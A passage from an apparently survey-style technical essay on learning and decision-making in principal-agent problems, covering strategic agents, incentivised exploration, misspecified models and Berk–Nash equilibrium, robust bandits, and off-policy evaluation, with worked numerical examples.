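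Once reports are nearly honest, the principal can learn from them what each type of agent prefers. It announces mechanisms under which different preferences would lead to different reports, and narrows down the possibilities much like a binary search. The number of reports needed grows only as a power of log T. The principal then explores with an upper confidence bound procedure that is optimistic about its own rewards but pessimistic about the agent's incentives, so it uses only mechanisms under which honest reports would be best for every set of preferences it has not ruled out. Total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best mechanism for an agent who considers only the current round.

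The simpler method of exploring first and then committing to one policy is less dependable. *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* finds that a principal using this method can recover the profit a myopic agent would otherwise keep because of his private information. The outcome is less clear-cut when the agent looks ahead.

### Protecting the agent's private information

A better-informed agent wants to protect that profit, which economists call *information rent*. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) considers an advertiser who bids through a learning algorithm on a platform. The advertiser's value for an advertising slot is fixed and unknown to the platform. The advertiser cannot tell whether the platform's pricing follows a stable pattern or adapts to past bids.

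Suppose 60 per cent of advertisers have a value of 0.2 and the rest have a value of 0.4. A platform that must post one price forever earns the most by charging 0.2, which leaves the second group a profit of 0.2 a round. An adaptive platform can charge 0.3 for a while. An advertiser using a good learning algorithm will soon bid often if its value is 0.4 and seldom if it is 0.2. The platform can then infer each advertiser's value, charge just below it, and take almost all of it.

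Okumura proves that every no-regret procedure has this weakness, including those with no swap regret. A no-regret learner has to respond almost optimally to any price that stays fixed long enough, and the response reveals the value. This does not contradict Lin and Chen's result, because their agent has no private information to reveal. Other standard methods fail as well. Upper confidence bound procedures reveal the value through their early choices. A procedure that settles on one action after a trial period lets the platform then raise the price of that action.

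Okumura's remedy treats the stability of the platform's terms as a hypothesis to test. The algorithm has three phases:

1. Try every action √T times in a fixed order that does not depend on the advertiser's value. Record how often each action wins a slot and what it costs on average.
2. Learn which action is best by eliminating those that are clearly worse. Each time an action is used, compare its recent results with the record from phase 1.
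3. If the confidence intervals for the old and new results no longer overlap, stop buying for good.

If the platform's terms are stable, the algorithm rarely stops by mistake, and its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. An adaptive platform learns nothing about the advertiser's value in phase 1, and it would lose all later revenue if it then changed its terms noticeably. So it earns the most by setting terms in advance and keeping to them. In the long run, the advertiser earns at least as much as under the platform's best fixed menu of terms, which in the example means it keeps the 0.2 a round.

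The protection may be weak over shorter horizons. With a million rounds, phase 1 gives 1,000 trials of each action. If the advertiser uses the standard margin for n trials, √(2 log T / n), which is about 0.17 here, the platform could raise its price from 0.2 to 0.36 without triggering the test. A simpler version of the algorithm uses about 24,000 trials of each action, which reduces the margin to 0.034 but raises regret under stable terms to order T^(2/3).

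The threat to leave also relies on the platform knowing the algorithm and maximising its revenue. If a shift in demand changed prices, the advertiser would permanently give up profitable business.

### Getting short-lived agents to explore

Some principals meet each agent only once. A travel app, for example, wants to find the better of two hotels, but each traveller books for one night and wants the best room now. The app can't make travellers experiment, and travellers gain nothing from what later ones learn. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry showed in 2014 that such an app can get travellers to explore by controlling what it tells them. Computer scientists call this *incentivised exploration*.

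Suppose hotel A is worth either 0.7 or 0.3 to every traveller, with equal probability. Hotel B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. A is worth 0.5 on average and B 0.4, so the first traveller picks A and reports what it was like. If the app publishes the report and A was worth 0.7, nobody tries B. There is a 20 per cent chance that A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 1, in which case every later traveller loses 0.3. The expected loss over 10,000 travellers is about 600.

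The app can instead withhold the report and only recommend a hotel. It recommends B to the second traveller whenever A turned out badly, and also one time in three when A turned out well. A traveller who hears "B" does not know which case applies. B is better by 0.1 on average in the first case and worse by 0.3 in the second. The first case is three times as likely, so following the advice is no worse than ignoring it. The same principle applied in the drug trial, where the company mixed some bad drugs in with the good ones it recommended.

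The third traveller is easier to persuade, because by then a recommendation of B may mean someone tried it and liked it. If the second traveller didn't try B, the app can always send the third one there. Everyone after that gets the better hotel. At most one traveller has to try B when A looks better, and that traveller's expected loss is 0.3.

This works only if some possible news about A would make B the better choice. If A were always worth at least 0.5, no recommendation could persuade a traveller to try B, and the app would have to offer a discount. Travellers must also understand the app's policy and not see one another's reviews.

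Camara and colleagues mention a less demanding method that Nicole Immorlica and colleagues proposed in 2020. The principal shows each agent an unbiased part of the past record, so the agent can draw conclusions from it without working out why the principal chose to show it. The method still learns at the best possible rate.

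## Detecting a wrong model or a wrong rule

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the model class contains the true model. If it does not, the decision-maker's early actions may affect which model it comes to prefer, because its actions determine what data it gets.

Suppose the bank considers only models A and B and uses posterior sampling, but age in fact has nothing to do with default. If everyone defaults with probability p, a loan to a younger applicant changes the expected log-likelihood ratio of A to B by

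(1 − p) log(0.95/0.70) − p log(0.30/0.05) = 0.305 − 2.097p.

A loan to an older applicant changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The sign flips at a default rate of 14.6 per cent, which leads to two very different outcomes:

| True default rate | Long-run behaviour | Bank's payoff per round | Best rule | Regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Lends to one age group forever | 0.04 | Lend to everyone, for 0.08 | About 400 |
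| 20 per cent | Switches between the groups forever | −0.02 | No loans, for 0 | About 200 |

Model A's rule is to lend to the younger group. At 10 per cent, following either model's rule produces evidence for that model, so which one the learner settles on depends on early luck. At 20 per cent, following either model's rule produces evidence against that model, so the learner can't settle on either.

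In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) call these regimes *self-confirming* and *self-defeating*. They prove that, apart from exact ties in the evidence, only one other regime is possible when posterior sampling chooses between two models that recommend different actions. In that regime, one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, and beliefs converge to it. For example, if 10 per cent of younger and 20 per cent of older applicants default, the bank settles on A, and A's rule is the best one even though A is wrong about both groups.

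### Berk–Nash equilibrium

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) showed that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand may keep changing its price forever. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) generalizes the problem and gives a numerical example. A seller with no costs can charge 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so it earns 68 or 20. It believes average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges.

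While the seller charges 2, the values a = 40 and b = 3 fit its sales perfectly. They also predict sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the seller raises its price to 10. It then sells only 2 units. The values that fit this result predict revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so the seller cuts its price back to 2 and can't settle on either price.

A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* describes where such a learner could settle if it may mix actions. It consists of a decision rule σ and a belief that meet two conditions:

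- Every action that σ uses has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to models θ that minimise K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) × KL(true distribution for a ‖ θ's distribution for a).

The second condition weights each action's prediction error by how often the learner takes that action. In the example's only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. Both prices then appear to earn 66.7 a round, but the seller loses 1.33 a round compared with always charging 2, or about 13,300 over 10,000 rounds.

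Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) covers cases where behaviour may not converge. It shows that beliefs concentrate on the models that come closest to the truth given how often the learner has taken each action so far. In one example, the learner alternates between two actions forever, but the share of rounds spent on each tends to one half. In another, with three actions, even the shares keep cycling, and each cycle takes longer than the last because each new round changes the shares by less.

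A learner's list of models, as well as its mistake, can affect whether it cycles. Dai and colleagues consider a firm that underestimates how strongly customers react to price and is unsure only about the overall level of demand. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs converge in a class of problems where actions and the unknown quantity vary continuously and a single number summarises the learner's beliefs. But if the firm considers just two levels of demand and uses posterior sampling, it may alternate between two prices forever. At the high price, the firm sells less than both models predict, which favours the low-demand model and its low price. When it switches to the low price, it sells more than both predict, which favours the high-demand model again.

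### Confidence without fit

If the true default rate is 10 per cent, then after 100 loans to younger applicants the bank typically favours A over B by about 14,000 to 1, even though A predicts 5 defaults and about 10 occur. The probabilities of the two models must add up to 1, so A's probability rises whenever B fits the data worse than A does, even if A also fits badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a learner in this position as converging "calmly to a wrong model and a suboptimal policy".

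Berk–Nash equilibrium allows a learner to keep a model that its own data contradict. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that the definition requires only the smallest divergence the class allows, which need not be zero. In the seller's equilibrium, the preferred model predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price, while actual sales average 2 and typically vary by only about 1. The seller would see the problem at once if it compared predictions with sales at each price, but Bayesian updating only compares the seller's models with one another.

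### Testing a model while using it

The simplest check is to compare predictions with outcomes separately for each context and action. An overall comparison can miss large errors. Suppose the bank lends to everyone during a test, and 10 per cent of younger and 25 per cent of older borrowers default. Model A predicts 5 and 30 per cent. With equal numbers in each group, the predicted and actual overall rates are both 17.5 per cent, so the overall comparison shows no error. But among 500 younger borrowers, A predicts 25 defaults and about 50 occur, which would almost never happen if A were true.

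The bank will want to check these figures as they come in, and this rules out an ordinary significance test, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the bank repeats a test at the 5 per cent level after every loan, it will eventually reject even a true model. A test based on betting avoids this problem. The bank starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that younger borrowers default 10 per cent of the time, against A's prediction of 5 per cent. Each default multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each repayment multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If A is right, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

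0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game of this kind, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. The bank can therefore check the stake after every loan and reject A as soon as it reaches 100. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the stake takes about 220 loans to reach 100.

If the bank does not know which rate to bet on, it can divide the stake among ten rates. As long as one of them is right, this adds at most about 110 loans to the test. To run 100 tests at once, for different contexts and actions, the bank can raise the threshold from 100 to 10,000. The chance of any false alarm then stays below 1 per cent, but each test takes about twice as long.

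These tests can't detect errors about actions the bank never takes. If it lends only to younger applicants, it may find out that A is wrong about them, but it will not find out that older applicants are safe. To learn that, it has to deliberately try actions on which the surviving models disagree. Suppose two models remain, both with a default rate of 10 per cent for younger applicants. One gives older applicants a rate of 10 per cent and the other 30 per cent. More loans to younger applicants would not help the bank choose between the models, but it can approve one older applicant in ten at random. If older applicants are safe, about 40 of these loans are enough to reject the 30 per cent model, and the bank can then earn an extra 0.04 a round. If they are risky, about 30 are enough to reject the other model, at a cost of about 5.

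Trials of this kind cannot reveal an error that all the surviving models share. For example, if every model assumes that default rates are the same all year, the bank also needs some trials spread over the year. The earlier limits on exploration still apply to any trial that could do irreversible harm.

### Models that leave some things open

Another approach is to use models that do not predict everything. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a framework in which a model M assigns a set M(a) of probability distributions to each action a. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on what the learner has done before. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the robot can only narrow down how people might behave.

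The *worst-case value* of an action is

f_M(a) = the lowest expected reward of a under any distribution in M(a).

*Robust regret* compares the learner with the action that has the highest worst-case value:

Regret(T) = T × (highest f_M(a) over all actions) − (expected total reward).

A model M is true if nature always stays within M's sets, so several models can be true at once. Suppose the bank's class includes models P and Q. Under P, at most 10 per cent of younger applicants default, and older ones may default at any rate. Under Q, at most 10 per cent of either group defaults. P's best rule lends only to younger applicants and guarantees 0.04 a round, while Q's lends to everyone and guarantees 0.08. If both groups default at a rate of 10 per cent, both models are true. A learner with low regret under every true model must then earn about 0.08 a round, so it can't keep lending only to younger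 applicants, as the bank did with models A and B.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a learner that maximises worst-case value. In one experiment, the first action succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change in every round. The learner always picks the second action because its chance of success is never below 0.4. It does not switch even if the first action keeps doing better, since nothing guarantees that this will continue.

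Aryal and colleagues also measured how much this caution reduces performance. In a second experiment, one action succeeds more often than the other, but in risky worlds it occasionally loses 1,000. They compared the cautious learner, which did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, with a Bayesian learner that did and took the action that looked best on average.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian learner's estimate | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, cautious |
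|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | 1 per cent | 610 | 9.6 |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution prevented large losses when the Bayesian learner badly underestimated the risk, but in mostly safe worlds it greatly increased regret.

### What the robust bounds settle

Appel and Kosoy's bounds determine which model classes permit regret of order T^α for some α < 1. These bounds use a version of the decision-estimation coefficient in which a model fits an estimate if the estimated distribution is within a tolerance ε of some distribution in the model's set. Such regret is possible if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the total estimation error grows no faster than T raised to some exponent below 1. It is impossible if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

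The exact rate is often uncertain. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound of order √T, ignoring estimation error. Over a million rounds, these are about 32,000 and 1,000.

Sets also make estimation harder. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action that yields 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 fits the model but is too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy handle this with a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's estimates don't fit it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits if the estimates overstate rewards. The procedure sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, which means no bettor can keep profiting and both kinds of error stay small.

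These methods give regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for linear problems and for multi-step decisions with finitely many states and actions. The best earlier bound for the multi-step problem was of order T^(2/3). But Appel and Kosoy do not provide efficient algorithms, so a learner might need few rounds but an impractical amount of computation in each.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for a linear case, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The learner repeats an action while the average outcome fits its current estimate of what is possible. When the mismatch is large enough, it updates the estimate and chooses again. It needs only about log T such updates. The first version of the method had regret of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T, working from the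 researchers' notes.

The method requires actions and outcomes to lie in balls, which are solid spheres in any number of dimensions. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if outcomes instead lie in a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. It also becomes NP-hard if the actions form a general polytope, a shape with flat sides. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem of these kinds. Finding an efficient learner for Appel and Kosoy's general setting remains an open problem.

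### Bounds with a term for model error

One can also keep precise models and add a term to the regret bound for their error. If the best model in the class is wrong by up to ε, the bound typically has the form

(regret if the class contained the truth) + C × ε × T,

where C is a constant. The term of order ηTζ² in Hong and colleagues' bound for KL-penalised learning also grows linearly with T. If ε is 0.01 and C is 1, the extra term is 100 after 10,000 rounds, the same as √T. After a million rounds it is 10,000, or ten times √T.

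Appel and Kosoy object that these bounds usually require a model to be nearly right everywhere, but realistic approximations often fail badly in some situations. Using sets lets the bank give a wide range of default rates for groups it knows little about and a narrow range for the rest.

Even when the bank uses sets, not knowing the true model lowers the payoff it can guarantee. If it replaces A's default rate of 5 per cent for younger applicants with a range from 0 to 10 per cent, the worst-case value of lending to them falls from 0.07 to 0.04 a round. The bank's robust regret may then be zero, but only because the benchmark is 0.03 lower. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the bank still earns 0.07, so its regret is −0.03 a round. A principal choosing between the two approaches should therefore compare the payoff each guarantees, which is the benchmark minus the regret, rather than regret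 alone.

### Judging a new rule from old decisions

Before adopting a new rule, the decision-maker can often estimate its value from decisions it has already made. The logs must record the *propensity* of each decision, which is the probability with which the old procedure chose that action. If the new rule π always picks a single action in each context, the *inverse-propensity estimate* of its value is

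(1/n) × Σ (payoff in case i) / (propensity in case i),

where the sum covers only the cases in which the logged action matches π's choice, and n is the number of all logged cases. Dividing by the propensity makes up for the matching cases that the old procedure left out by chance. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced this kind of weighting for surveys in 1952.

Suppose a hospital has logged 1,000 cases, each with a propensity of 0.1. The new rule matches the logged treatment in 100 of them, and the average payoff in those 100 cases is 0.3, for a total of 30. Dividing that total by the propensity of 0.1 gives 300, and dividing 300 by all 1,000 cases gives an estimated value of 0.3 for the new rule.

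Rare actions make the estimate much less precise. If each payoff is 0 or 1 and the true value is 0.3, the typical error is as follows:

| Propensity | Expected matches in 1,000 cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.55 |

With a propensity of 0.001, the estimate is zero about three-quarters of the time and at least 1 otherwise. A few rare actions can also cause most of the error. If the propensity is 0.5 in 99 per cent of cases and 0.001 in the other 1 per cent, the rare cases account for over 80 per cent of the variance. Capping the weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

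If the old procedure never took an action, its logs contain no information about that action's results. For example, a bank that has always refused older applicants has no matching cases for evaluating a rule that would lend to them. The formula then counts every such loan as earning zero, so the bank has to check for missing cases itself. The estimate is also biased if clerks based their decisions on something they did not record, such as an applicant's manner.

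The *doubly robust estimate* combines the logs with a model's predictions. It averages the predicted payoffs of the new rule's choices over all cases, and then adds a correction from the matching cases:

(1/n) × [ Σ (predicted payoff of π's choice) + Σ (actual payoff − predicted payoff) / propensity ].

The second sum covers only matching cases. If the model predicts a payoff of 0.25 in every case, the correction is 0.05, and the hospital's estimate is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. If the model predicts 0.9, the correction is −0.6, and the estimate is still 0.3. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Lihong Li applied it to decision rules in 2011.

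Good predictions also reduce the effect of chance. Suppose 120 cases happen to match instead of 100, again with an average payoff of 0.3. The inverse-propensity estimate rises to 0.36, but the doubly robust one, with a prediction of 0.25, rises only to 0.31. In the original example, the standard error falls from 0.054 to 0.046 with the doubly robust estimate. The reduction is small because a prediction of 0.25 does little to identify which patients will do well.

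Picking the rule with the highest estimate introduces another error, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. If 100 rules all have a true value of 0.3 and their estimates have independent errors of 0.054, the highest estimate will be about 0.44. The hospital should therefore evaluate the chosen rule again on cases that were not used to choose it.

### Signs of failure

A decision-maker can't observe its regret directly, but it can use random trials to estimate what other rules would have earned. If the gap between those earnings and its own grows linearly, learning has probably stopped helping. In the example where everyone defaults at 10 per cent, the bank is about 100 behind after 2,500 rounds, 200 after 5,000 and 400 after 10,000. If regret grew like √T, where T is the number of rounds, each doubling of T would add only about 41 per cent. Linear growth is not always a fault,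 because the rule that would have earned more may break a constraint that the principal imposed.

A rule that has stopped changing may be the best one, or the decision-maker may have stopped collecting data that could change it. Counting recent trials for each context and action helps to distinguish these cases. If the bank has made no loans to older applicants since round 40, its stable rule is no evidence that they are risky. A rule that keeps switching after thousands of rounds can be a sign of wrong models, as in the example with a default rate of 20 per cent.

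A rule with a good average payoff can still fail badly in particular contexts. Suppose a hospital's old rule gives every group of patients an average payoff of 0.75. A new rule raises the overall average to 0.77 by giving 95 per cent of patients 0.8, but it gives the other 5 per cent only 0.2. In a log of 1,000 cases with a propensity of 0.1, the estimate for that small group would depend on only about five patients whose logged treatment matches the new rule's choice. The hospital would need many more logged cases from this group to measure the harm reliably.
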